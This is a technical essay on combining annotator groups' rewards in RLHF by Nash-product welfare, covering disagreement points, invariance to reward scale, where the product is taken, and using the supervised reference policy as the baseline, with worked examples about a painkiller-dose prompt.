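# Nash-product welfare and the choice of disagreement point in language-model alignment

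## Combining several annotator types' rewards by a product

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, then adjust it using people's judgments of its answers. The usual method for this adjustment is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a separate model learns from their choices to score any response, and further training raises the language model's average score. Each response gets a single score, so that score has to combine the judgments of people who may want opposite things.

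Nash-product welfare is a rule for combining rewards when groups of annotators disagree. It keeps a separate score for each group and trains the model to maximise the product of the groups' gains over a fallback outcome, which bargaining theory calls the disagreement point. The mathematician John Nash derived the product in 1950 for two people bargaining over a joint benefit. Two bargainers usually know what happens if they fail to agree. Annotators, however, have never met, and the model will answer whether or not they agree, so someone has to choose the fallback for them, and that choice can change the trained model a good deal.

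### Rewards, types and policies

The step from comparisons to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model. Each response y to a prompt x has a number, its reward r(x,y), and the chance that an annotator prefers y to another response y′ depends only on the difference of the two rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen, and when one's reward is higher by 2, it is chosen about 88% of the time. Developers fit the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. Because these probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, the comparisons don't determine the zero of the reward scale. The size of a difference measures how consistently people choose. Annotators who pick the same response 99 times in 100 get a difference of about 4.6, and annotators who pick it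 three times in four get about 1.1, whether or not the first group cares more about the matter.

Fitting one reward to everybody's comparisons implicitly settles their disagreements. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) relates this to an old voting rule. With unlimited data and no restriction on the scores, the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example where this fails. Half of a population values three options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. When their comparisons are pooled, every pair of options is tied, so the single reward cannot distinguish them, and sampling noise may lead to a choice worth 1 to one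 half and 0 to the other. Fitting a separate reward to each half reveals B as a compromise worth ½ to both.

An annotator type is a group of annotators whose preferences can be modelled with a single reward function rᵢ(x,y). Zhong and colleagues assume that the data come with type labels. When they don't, the types have to be inferred with a mixture model. *MiCRo* (2025) treats each recorded choice as coming from one of K hidden subpopulations, each with its own Bradley–Terry reward, and lets their proportions vary with the prompt. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) fits a mixture by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which type produced each judgment and refitting each type's reward to its share of the judgments.

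Hidden annotator types cannot always be recovered from preference data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the types, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Halpern and colleagues report a milder requirement from other work, that one comparison per annotator is too little but two from the same annotator suffice under some structural assumptions. The two results rest on different models and are not fully consistent. Under either one, a dataset with one anonymous comparison per person is not enough to estimate the separate rewards that the product requires.

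The remaining ingredients concern the language model itself. Its policy π is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt, and the value Vᵢ(π) is the average reward that type i receives under that policy. Preference training starts from a reference policy π_ref, a model that developers have already fine-tuned on good example answers. To stop the trained model from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, they subtract a KL penalty, and with a single reward the objective becomes

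average of r(x,y) under π, minus β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Chakraborty and colleagues write the objective in this form, in which a larger β holds the model closer to the reference. Halpern and colleagues put β in the denominator, so their larger β holds it less tightly, and anyone comparing settings across papers should check which convention is in use.

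### A prompt about a painkiller

The example used from here on has invented numbers, and its results come from elementary algebra, not published findings. A user asks what dose of a painkiller to take. Type 1 annotators want a plain answer, and type 2 annotators want a careful one.

| Response | Reward to type 1 | Reward to type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| D, a direct answer | 10 | 0 |
| W, a cautious answer | 0 | 10 |
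| R, a refusal | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the model answers D with probability p and W otherwise. Then V₁ = 10p and V₂ = 10(1 − p). The refusal, R, gives (1, 5). A mixture with p = 0.3 gives (3, 7), which is better for both types, so if a policy gives R any probability, moving that probability to D and W in the right proportions makes both types better off. The mixtures of D and W form the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where neither type can gain without the other losing. The example includes R because a refusal is an obvious candidate for the fallback.

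### The sum, the minimum and the product

The utilitarian rule ranks outcomes by the sum of the values, or equivalently their mean. It counts every unit of reward equally, which is appealing, but it can favor an outcome that leaves someone with nothing. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that it ranks an outcome worth 10 to one user and 0 to another above an outcome worth 4 to each. In the painkiller example, it can't choose between mixtures of D and W, because they all have the same sum.

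The egalitarian rule, at the other end, uses the minimum of the types' rewards, so it raises the value of whichever type is worst off. Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter Tulu2 with this rule. In their movie-review data, a majority cared about positive sentiment and a minority about brevity. They report win rates more than 16% better on average than conventional RLHF, and over 33% better for minority groups, without a loss for the majority. Both models are small by present standards, but the result is in the expected direction.

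The Nash product multiplies the values. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the annotators and 1 to the other half. The sums tie, but the products are 4 and 3, so the product favours the response with broader approval. A near-zero value for any type sharply lowers the product, but unlike the minimum, the product still increases when a type that is already doing well gains more.

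All three belong to one family. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, use it in its isoelastic form, in which uᵢ is the utility of person (or type) i and α ≥ 0 is the degree of aversion to inequality:

W_α = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α))/n]^(1/(1−α)) for α ≠ 1, and W₁ = (u₁ × … × uₙ)^(1/n).

The formula gives the mean at α = 0 and the root of the product (which has the same maximiser as the product itself) at α = 1, and it approaches the minimum as α grows without limit. The case α = 1 needs its own expression because the first one divides by zero there; its limit is the exponential of the average logarithm, which is the root of the product. A small increase in uᵢ carries a weight proportional to uᵢ^(−α), so at α = 1 a one per cent improvement counts the same for every type, whatever its starting level.

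That has a consequence which no other member of the family shares. Triple all of type 2's rewards in the example, so that V₂ = 30(1 − p), and the best mixture for a given α satisfies

(1 − p)/p = 3^((1−α)/α).

With α = ½ the direct answer gets probability 0.25, and with α = 2 it gets about 0.63. The type with the inflated scale benefits when α < 1 and loses when α > 1. The factor of 3 drops out only at α = 1. Fan and colleagues, who write the family with 1 − α as its parameter, list this as one of the attractions of Nash welfare, since nobody has to tune the relative scales of the rewards.

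The practical effect of the choice of rule is less clear than the algebra suggests. Bakker and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter model write 16 candidate consensus statements on British political questions for small groups of participants, predicted each member's agreement with each statement, and picked the statement with the highest group welfare. They found no reliable difference in average or minimum agreement when they varied the welfare function. One plausible reason is that the candidates were all attempts at consensus. When a statement suits nearly everyone, most sensible rules will select it. The rules give different results when one type's gain is another's loss, as in the painkiller example.

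### Nash's bargaining problem

The isoelastic formula presupposes a zero of utility, but in Nash's original problem the zero has to be chosen. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate in several ways, each with some utility for each person. He constructs the utilities from choices among lotteries, which fix neither a zero nor a unit, since if u describes a person's preferences, so does au + b for any positive a. Nash then assigns utility zero to the outcome of no cooperation for both people, leaving only the unit of each scale free.

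Nash assumes that the set of available utility pairs is bounded, includes its edges, and is convex, which means that a lottery between two available outcomes is also available. A language model satisfies convexity because it can choose between responses at random, and each utility is an average over its responses. The solution must then meet three requirements.

- Efficiency: no other available point is better for both people.
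- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the solution is still available, it remains the solution.
- Symmetry: if the set of options looks the same from both sides, the two people end up with equal utility.

Later treatments usually list a fourth axiom, invariance to the unit and zero of each utility scale, which Nash had built into the set-up.

From these he proves that the solution is the point with the largest product u₁ × u₂ among those where both people gain. He chooses units that make this point (1, 1). No available point can then have u₁ + u₂ above 2, because some lottery between such a point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The set of available points therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side along the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If every point in the square were available, efficiency and symmetry would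 make (1, 1) the solution. By independence, (1, 1) is still the solution when the options are limited to the original set.

In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's table of utilities, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5 compared with keeping their own things, so the product of their gains is 60.

The extension to n players is direct. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), an RLHF paper about credit assignment and not about annotator types, sets it out with a disagreement point dᵢ for each player, the utility that player receives if there is no agreement. Carried over to annotator types, the objective is to maximise

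(V₁(π) − d₁) × (V₂(π) − d₂) × … × (Vₙ(π) − dₙ)

over policies that give every type a positive gain. Maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains comes to the same thing. The condition on the gains is not a formality: two shortfalls of 3 multiply to +9, and a program that computes the bare product would count that as a success.

Economists also use the product outside bargaining. *The Nash Social Welfare Function* (Nakamura and Kaneko, 1979) ranks the states of a whole society by measuring welfare from an origin, which is assumed to be one of the worst states for every individual. Nobody can fall below zero with such an origin, whereas a disagreement point may be quite good, and many policies may leave some type worse off than it. The formulas of Bakker and colleagues, Fan and colleagues and Halpern and colleagues also contain no dᵢ, which amounts to fixing the zero in advance. In the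 painkiller example, that zero would be the point (0, 0), which no response yields, because W is the worst response for type 1 and D is the worst for type 1's opponents.

Symmetry also means something different for annotators than for bargainers. Nash interprets it as equal bargaining skill. Annotator types do not bargain, so for them symmetry is a decision to count each type once, whatever its size. The result then depends on the number of types, K, which the developer picks in *MiCRo*. If a mixture model with K = 3 split type 2 of the example into two identical types, their preference would enter the product twice, and with d at zero the probability of the direct answer would fall from ½ to ⅓. Raising each gain to a power equal to the type's share of the population fixes this, but the shares must then be justified. Zhong and colleagues take the set of parties and their weights as given.

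*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) seeks the equilibrium of a game between two policies, where each policy's payoff is its chance of producing the preferred response. Despite the name, the method uses no product of gains and no disagreement point.

### Rescaling and shifting a type's rewards

Suppose that someone replaces type i's rewards by a × rᵢ + b, with a positive, and changes the disagreement value in the same way. The new gain is

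(a × Vᵢ(π) + b) − (a × dᵢ + b) = a × (Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ).

Every policy's product grows by the same factor a, so the policy that was best is still best.

The proof needs dᵢ to move along with the rewards. In the painkiller example, the product to maximise is (10p − d₁) × (10(1 − p) − d₂). Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives 10p − d₁ = 10(1 − p) − d₂, which means that the two gains are equal at the optimum, and therefore

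p = (10 + d₁ − d₂)/20.

Each type receives its disagreement value plus half of the remainder, (10 − d₁ − d₂)/2. This formula holds when d₁ + d₂ is below 10, since otherwise no policy gives both types a gain, and when the resulting p lies between 0 and 1. If p falls outside that range, the optimum is the nearer endpoint. Within the range, raising a type's disagreement value by one unit shifts p by 0.05 in that type's favor.

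The formula gives p = 0.5 with d = (0, 0) and p = 0.4 with d = (0, 2). Tripling both type 2's rewards and its disagreement value, which becomes 6, leaves p at 0.4. Tripling the rewards but leaving the disagreement value at 2 raises p to about 0.47. This mistake is easy to make, for instance by normalising the rewards after the disagreement values have been written into a configuration file.

The next table shows the probability of the direct answer under each rule when only type 2's rewards change and d stays at (0, 0).

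| Type 2's rewards | Sum | Minimum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | any p | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All tripled | 0 (always W) | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| All raised by 5 | any p | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Adding a constant to one annotator type's rewards doesn't change which policy maximizes the sum of rewards across types, but multiplying them by a positive constant can. The policy that maximizes the product can change when a constant is added, but not when the rewards are rescaled. Either change can affect which policy maximizes the minimum.

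Whether the product should ignore scale depends on what the scale measures. If type 2's reward gaps are larger only because its annotators answer more consistently, a rule that always picks W because of those gaps wrongly treats consistency as greater need, and the product avoids this error. But if type 2 has three times as much at stake in a question about drug doses, the product ignores that too. Using the sum assumes that the strength of different people's preferences can be compared. Bakker and colleagues openly make this assumption for simplicity, but Bradley–Terry rewards fitted separately for each type provide little evidence for it.

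In the last row of the table, adding 5 to each of type 2's rewards makes type 2 appear well off even when the model always answers directly, so the optimum shifts towards type 1. Type 2's value on the original scale falls from 5 to 2.5. Keeping d₂ at zero while raising the rewards by 5 is the same as lowering d₂ to −5 on the original scale, and the formula gives 15/20 = 0.75 either way. This is a problem for anyone using the product, because both versions of type 2's rewards predict the same choices in every comparison an annotator could make.

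## Deciding where the product is taken: per response, per prompt or over all prompts

The painkiller example has one prompt, but a deployed model answers many, and its answers vary even when the prompt stays the same. The objective therefore averages over both responses and prompts. A developer can multiply the types' gains before both averages, between them, or after both. The order makes no difference when the types' rewards are summed, but it matters when their gains are multiplied. In the painkiller example, it determines whether the model always refuses or never refuses.

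### Three formulas

Vᵢ(π,x) is the average reward that type i receives at prompt x, and dᵢ(x) is its disagreement value there. The developer can maximise any of the following.

- Per response: the average, over prompts x and responses y drawn from π, of (r₁(x,y) − d₁(x)) × … × (rₙ(x,y) − dₙ(x)).
- Per prompt: the average, over prompts x, of (V₁(π,x) − d₁(x)) × … × (Vₙ(π,x) − dₙ(x)).
- Over all prompts: (V₁(π) − d₁) × … × (Vₙ(π) − dₙ), where Vᵢ(π) and dᵢ are the averages of Vᵢ(π,x) and dᵢ(x) over prompts.

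The same question arises in reinforcement learning with several objectives, where each outcome has a list of rewards and a utility function turns that list into one number. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) distinguishes the utility of an average outcome, the average utility of whole runs, and the accumulated utility of each separate reward. These agree when the utility function is linear but can lead to different best policies when it isn't. A reward model usually scores a finished reply once, so for a single reply the last two are both the per-response form.

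For the painkiller prompt with d = (0, 0), the direct answer D has a product of 10 × 0 = 0, the cautious answer W has 0 × 10 = 0, and the refusal R has 1 × 5 = 5. Under the per-response form, a policy's score is 5 times its probability of refusing, so the best policy always refuses and the types get (1, 5). Under the per-prompt form, the even mixture of D and W gives (5, 5) and a product of 25, against 5 for the refusal. Always refusing is worse on average for type 1 than the even mixture and no better for type 2, and a mixture with slightly more weight on W is better than refusing for both types.

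*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example that also uses a product. One policy's average return on each of two objectives is 1.5 times another policy's, but the product of its returns is zero on every run. It therefore scores higher than the other policy if returns are averaged before they are multiplied, but lower if they are multiplied first. *Multi-User Dueling Bandits* (2026) studies learning from pairwise comparisons by several users, and it averages first. It defines each user's utility as the expected score under a randomised policy, and its objective is the product of those utilities. With a single prompt, this is the per-prompt form.

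Taking the product per response or per prompt gives the same result if the model may give only one response to each prompt, because the average over responses then has just one term. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses deterministic policies of this kind and averages the products over prompts, while a later version of the paper multiplies values averaged over all prompts. In the painkiller example, a deterministic policy would refuse under any of the formulas, since there is only one prompt and the policy cannot mix responses.

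Two prompts are enough to show how taking the product per prompt differs from taking it over all prompts. Suppose both prompts are equally common and the model can mix the two options at each. Each pair gives the rewards to type 1 and type 2.

| | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | (10, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Prompt B | (2, 0) | (0, 10) |

At prompt A, choosing the first option with probability p gives a product of 10p × 2(1 − p), which is largest at p = ½. The same holds at prompt B. Type 1 then gets 5 from A and 1 from B, type 2 gets 1 from A and 5 from B, and each has a total of 6. The product over both prompts is largest when the model always takes the first option at A and the second at B. Each type then gives up the 2 it could get from one prompt and gets 10 from the other, so the product of the totals is 100 instead of 36. The per-response form cannot rank the four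 options, because each has a product of zero.

### Choosing between the forms

The usual argument for multiplying first is that people often live with one outcome, not an average. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects, where each patient cares about their own result. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) turns this into a rule by using the average utility if the user runs the policy once and the utility of the average outcome if the user benefits from many runs.

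The argument carries over to annotator types only in part. The patient values both the cure and the absence of side effects, so a treatment that fails on either is bad for that patient. A type 1 user who asks about a dose cares about r₁ and not r₂, so the product for that one response isn't this user's utility. The user does care about the risk of getting the cautious answer. If r₁ were a utility of the kind Nash constructed from choices among lotteries, its average would already account for the user's attitude to that risk. But Bradley–Terry rewards come from choices between definite responses, so they don't show that a type 1 user is indifferent between a sure 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The case for the per-response form is stronger when both types read the same text, as with the consensus statements of Bakker and colleagues, because one response has to serve everyone and mixing doesn't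 help a group that will see only one draw.

The choice between the other two forms depends on whether a gain at one prompt makes up for a loss at another. It does for a type as a whole, but not for a person of type 2 who only asks questions like prompt A, because the gains at prompt B go to other people. This matters most when the prompts come from different users with different needs, as they normally do for a public chatbot. A developer could compromise by taking the product separately within each subject area, so that no type loses all the medical questions in return for winning all the political ones.

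Both forms still offer a minimum guarantee. Let gᵢ* be type i's gain under the policy with the largest product, and gᵢ its gain under any other policy. A small step from the best policy towards the other one can't raise the sum of the logarithms, which means that

g₁/g₁* + … + gₙ/gₙ* ≤ n.

Now let the other policy be the one that type i likes most among those that leave no type below the disagreement point. Every term is then zero or positive, so gᵢ/gᵢ* is at most n, and type i receives at least 1/n of its largest possible gain. In the two-prompt example, each type could gain at most 12 in total, so each is guaranteed at least 6. The per-prompt form gives each type exactly 6, because it gives each type half of its maximum at every prompt. The product over all prompts gives each type 10 but guarantees no minimum gain at either prompt.

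Economists call this guarantee proportionality. *Fairness Concepts for Indivisible Items with Externalities* (2021) defines it for public decisions: each of n people gets at least 1/n of the most they could get from all the issues together. No method can guarantee this when a group must settle several issues at once without mixing, but Conitzer, Freeman and Shah (2016) show in *Fair Public Decision Making* that maximising the Nash product across the issues satisfies or approximates three relaxed versions of it. Their result supports taking the product over all prompts, although in their setting every decision affects the same people.

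The per-response form is the easiest to compute. The product for each response is just another scalar reward, and an ordinary RLHF program can maximise it. The other forms don't allow this shortcut, because, as *AETDICE* (2026) explains for reinforcement learning in general, a nonlinear rule and an average can't trade places. The per-prompt form needs an estimate of each type's value at each prompt, and that takes several sampled responses. With two types, d = (0, 0) and m samples, multiplying the two sample averages gives in expectation

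(1 − 1/m) × V₁(π,x) × V₂(π,x) + (1/m) × (average of r₁(x,y) × r₂(x,y)).

With m = 1, only the second term remains, which is the per-response form. A developer who samples one response per prompt and multiplies its rewards has therefore switched to the per-response objective, perhaps without noticing. With eight samples, the expected product for the even mixture of D and W is about 21.9 instead of 25. This error is smaller for the product over all prompts, because each type has a single average taken over thousands of prompts.

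The per-prompt form also doesn't specify how to combine the products from different prompts. This choice matters because a real network shares its parameters across prompts and so can't adjust each answer independently. Improving one answer may worsen another. If the objective averages the products, tripling both types' gains at one prompt gives that prompt nine times the weight. Averaging the logarithms of the products avoids this, because the tripling then only adds a constant.

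### What comparisons leave undetermined

All three formulas subtract something from the rewards, and pairwise comparisons restrict what that can sensibly be. The constant that they leave open, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also points out, need not be the same everywhere. Annotators compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt can have its own constant, and each type can have its own constants too. If rᵢ(x,y) fits type i's choices, then so does

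r̃ᵢ(x,y) = rᵢ(x,y) + cᵢ(x)

for any function cᵢ of the prompt, because cᵢ(x) drops out of r̃ᵢ(x,y) − r̃ᵢ(x,y′). The converse also holds. The function σ is strictly increasing, so two reward functions that predict the same probability for every pair must have the same differences, and can only differ by a constant at each prompt. More comparisons of the same kind won't determine it. A network still has to output some number, and its constant comes from details of training that have nothing to do with what annotators want.

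For a single reward model this is harmless. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that such a model only needs to rank responses correctly. With a product of several types' gains, correct rankings are not enough, but there is a way to remove the constants. Let b be a baseline behaviour, such as a fixed reply or another policy. The probabilities of a policy's responses add up to 1, so replacing rᵢ by r̃ᵢ raises both values by the same amount:

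Ṽᵢ(π,x) − Ṽᵢ(b,x) = (Vᵢ(π,x) + cᵢ(x)) − (Vᵢ(b,x) + cᵢ(x)) = Vᵢ(π,x) − Vᵢ(b,x).

The gain over the baseline is the same for every reward function that fits the comparisons. If the gain is instead measured from a fixed number dᵢ, it becomes Vᵢ(π,x) + cᵢ(x) − dᵢ, which still includes the arbitrary constant cᵢ(x). In the painkiller example, raising type 2's rewards by 5 also raises the refusal's reward to type 2 from 5 to 10, so gains over the refusal don't change, but gains over a fixed d₂ all grow by 5.

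For the constants to cancel, the same reward model has to score the policy and the baseline, since a retrained model may have different constants. For the product over all prompts, both averages must also use the same prompts with the same weights; otherwise the average of cᵢ(x) differs between them and doesn't cancel. If a developer uses a declared zero instead, the product over all prompts leaves only one unknown average per type, while the per-prompt and per-response forms leave an unknown constant for every type at every prompt.

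In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) draw a stronger conclusion from the same freedom. They prove that, under mild conditions, if a rule for combining the types' rewards for a response ranks responses identically whatever the constants are, it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. This rules out the minimum and the Nash product, and they recommend the average reward. Their proof applies to rules that use only the rewards of the response being evaluated. A product of gains also uses the baseline's rewards, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

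This does escape the theorem of Shirali and colleagues, but the product of gains then changes with the baseline. They point out that the Borda count also falls outside their theorem because it depends on other responses, and they trace its faults to that dependence, because its winner can change with the alternatives that developers happen to sample. But the baseline, unlike the arbitrary constant it replaces, is a behaviour that somebody chose, so people can at least inspect it and argue about it.

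Park and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, show how easily the constants survive. They combine n annotators' rewards for each response by the rule

(1/α) × log[(exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αrₙ))/n],

which approaches the mean as α goes to 0 and the minimum as α goes to minus infinity. They list translation independence among its merits. Adding one constant to everybody's rewards indeed changes nothing, but a separate constant cᵢ multiplies annotator i's term by exp(αcᵢ) and so acts as a weight. With α = −1 in the painkiller example, D and W score about 0.7 and the refusal about 1.7. After an increase of 5 in all of type 2's rewards, D scores about 5.7, W still about 0.7 and the refusal still about 1.7, so the choice moves from the refusal to the direct answer.

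Park and colleagues bound the size of the reward parameters but describe no step that gives the annotators a common zero or spread before aggregation. They do subtract the average combined reward on reference data. Because they subtract it after combining the rewards, it is the same number for every policy under given reward functions, and it removes the annotators' separate constants only when α = 0. They mention dividing each reward by that annotator's minimum as a possible extension but leave it out. In the painkiller example both minimums are zero, so the division would fail.

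One of their theorems does link the annotators' scales. It says that combining rewards is equivalent to pooling the annotators' choice probabilities, assuming all annotators share a lower bound on their rewards. The equivalence seems to require more than a shared lower bound. Each annotator's probabilities are exp(reward) divided by the sum of exp(reward) over all responses, so unless α = 0, the two methods generally agree only if that sum is the same for every annotator. Requiring equal sums would itself be a normalisation, and we can't tell from comparisons whether it is the right one.

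### What the size of a learned reward measures

Subtracting a baseline fixes the zero of each type's utility but not its scale. The Bradley–Terry model can be derived by assuming that an annotator assigns a utility to each response, adds random noise to both, and picks the higher total. If the noise of type i has scale sᵢ, the chance of picking y over y′ is σ((uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))/sᵢ), so only the ratio of utility to noise can be learned from the comparisons. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) fixes the noise scale at 1 for all users, as is standard. If one type has the same utilities as another but half the noise, its learned rewards are then twice as large. Larger learned rewards may therefore mean that annotators care more, but they may also mean that annotators are better informed, more careful, or working from clearer instructions.

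Aouad and colleagues mostly interpret consistency as strength of preference, and they show that fitting one reward to everyone discounts it. In their example, 70% of users prefer an option to the alternative by 1 unit, and 30% oppose it by M units. The single fitted reward ranks the option above the alternative however large M becomes, although with M = 10 the average utility is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3. Fitting a separate reward to each type of user and adding these rewards, weighted by each type's share, reverses the ranking in favour of the consistent minority. They also set the utility of one "outside option" to zero for every user. This doesn't change how an average ranks the options, but in a product it would make the outside option the baseline behaviour.

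A mixture model adds differences in reward scale that don't reflect people's attitudes, because it assigns some annotators to the wrong type. Suppose the true members of a type prefer one response 98% of the time, but one in ten of the annotators assigned to it has exactly the opposite preferences. The recorded rate falls to 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 2%, about 88%, and the fitted reward difference falls from 3.9 to 2.0. A sum of rewards would then give this type about half the influence on that question that it would have had with correct sorting. The product's ranking of policies doesn't change when all of a type's rewards shrink by the same factor, which is a good reason to use the product with inferred types. But the correction is incomplete, because the error doesn't shrink every reward difference equally. Where the true members prefer a response only 60% of the time, the same error reduces the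 difference by about a fifth instead of a half.

Scale invariance also does not cover rescaling at a single prompt. Multiplying type 1's rewards and disagreement value by 3 only at prompt A can change the policy that maximises the product over all prompts, because the trade-off between A and B depends on how much type 1 has at stake in each. In the two-prompt example, stakes of 10 and 2 mean that type 1 annotators pick their preferred option about 99.995% of the time at A and 88% at B. Distinguishing a stake of 10 from one of 8 would require distinguishing a rate of one dissenting choice in 22,000 from one in 3,000, and hardly any preference dataset has enough judgments on one pair to do that.

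Under the per-prompt form, a factor that scales a type's utilities at one prompt doesn't affect the choice at that prompt. If the objective averages the logarithms over prompts, the factor has no effect even when a network shares its parameters across prompts. The per-prompt form is therefore safer unless a developer has separate evidence that annotators answer more consistently when more is at stake, such as their own ratings of how much each question matters to them. In the two-prompt example, however, the per-prompt form gives each type 6 units when it could have had 10.

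## Using the supervised reference policy as the baseline

Measuring gains from a baseline behaviour removes the arbitrary constants. Every developer who does preference training already has a candidate baseline, the supervised fine-tuned reference policy, and each party's reward under that policy can serve as the disagreement point. Zhong and colleagues subtract each party's worst reward, but name the reward under a reference policy as the alternative. In the painkiller example, the trained model keeps the reference policy's leanings almost unchanged, so this baseline is less neutral than it looks, although it only requires that training leave nobody worse off.

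### Computing the disagreement point

For each prompt x, the developer samples m responses y₁, …, yₘ from the reference policy, scores them with every type's reward model, and averages the scores:

dᵢ(x) = (rᵢ(x,y₁) + … + rᵢ(x,yₘ))/m.

Type i's gain on prompt x is Vᵢ(π,x) − dᵢ(x), and the Nash product for the full set of prompts uses the averages of both terms across prompts. The disagreement values contain sampling error, but the developer needs to compute them only once because the reference policy stays fixed during training.

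In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) use a similar procedure to combine a helpfulness reward with a harmlessness reward. They sample 64 responses per prompt from the supervised model, score them, and train two other models to predict the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for any prompt. They need both because they measure from a quantile of the reference rewards, whereas a disagreement point needs only the mean.

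The supervised reference policy is what users would get if the developer skipped preference training, so a gain over it is easy to interpret, and sampling from it takes little compute. The reward models should also be fairly reliable there, because they were trained on text like the text they score for d. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, describe the usual way of collecting comparisons, in which the supervised model writes both responses and an annotator picks one. The worst possible response, by contrast, may be something no annotator saw. Finally, the product only allows policies that give every type a gain, so no type loses on average.

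Suppose the reference policy answers the painkiller question directly (D) 60% of the time, cautiously (W) 20% of the time, and refuses (R) the other 20%. Then

d₁ = 0.6 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2 and d₂ = 0.6 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.0.

The formula for the best mixture gives p = (10 + 6.2 − 3.0)/20 = 0.66. The trained model's values are 6.6 and 3.4, and each type gains 0.4.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two alternatives to the Nash product, and with this baseline both give the same answer for this prompt. The egalitarian solution maximises the smallest gain, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. With d = (6.2, 3.0), neither type can gain more than 0.8 without pushing the other below its disagreement value, so both rules also choose p = 0.66.

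The guarantee of no loss covers only average learned rewards. The per-prompt form guarantees this average at each prompt, while the product over all prompts guarantees only the average across them. The per-response form doesn't work with this baseline, because a direct answer leaves type 2 below 3.0 and either other response leaves type 1 below 6.2. Even when both types' averages rise, the risk of a bad response may grow. In the example, a type 1 user's chance of getting the cautious answer, the worst one for that type, rises from 20% to 34%, and a type 2 user's chance of getting the direct answer rises from 60% to 66%. Both averages still rise because the refusals disappear.

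### How the demonstrations shape the result

Let the reference policy answer directly with probability a, cautiously with probability b, and refuse with probability c. Then d₁ = 10a + c and d₂ = 10b + 5c, and putting these into the formula gives

p = a + 0.3c.

Training keeps every direct and cautious answer that the reference policy would have given and replaces the refusals with a mixture of 30% direct and 70% cautious answers. That mixture is worth (3, 7), so each type gets 2 more from it than from a refusal. The annotators' preferences therefore determine only what replaces the refusals.

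Supervised fine-tuning makes the demonstration answers as probable as possible, so a sufficiently flexible model reproduces their proportions. If 60% of the demonstration writers answered directly, then a = 0.6. If instead 20% had answered directly and 60% cautiously, with the share of refusals unchanged, the trained model would answer directly 26% of the time rather than 66%, even though the annotators and their rewards are the same.

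Real models take on the opinions in their demonstrations. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3 and Qwen-3 models on two public datasets, WildChat and Alpaca, and classified their answers to 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. WildChat contains real users' conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains synthetic instructions and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral stance by 0.38. Alpaca raised it by 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15. Since models wrote many of these demonstrations, the views in the reference policy may not belong to any group of people the developer could name.

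Bhatia and colleagues conclude that later preference training rarely changes these values, though they report some sizeable shifts, including a 0.27 rise in support on climate change under one method. They attribute the usual lack of change to standard datasets, in which the preferred and rejected responses express much the same values. When they built a dataset with a clear contrast, preference training did change the models' stances. Better preference data wouldn't have this effect in the painkiller example, because the annotators' rewards there are already exact and sharply opposed, and the objective still preserves the reference policy's 60 to 20 split.

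### When the reference leaves little to gain

Suppose the reference policy never refuses and answers directly 60% of the time and cautiously 40%. Then d = (6, 4), which is on the Pareto frontier, so training can't raise either utility without lowering the other. The same is true of a reference policy that answers directly 95% of the time, with d = (9.5, 0.5). Maximizing the Nash product therefore can't correct even an extreme imbalance if the reference policy is already on the frontier.

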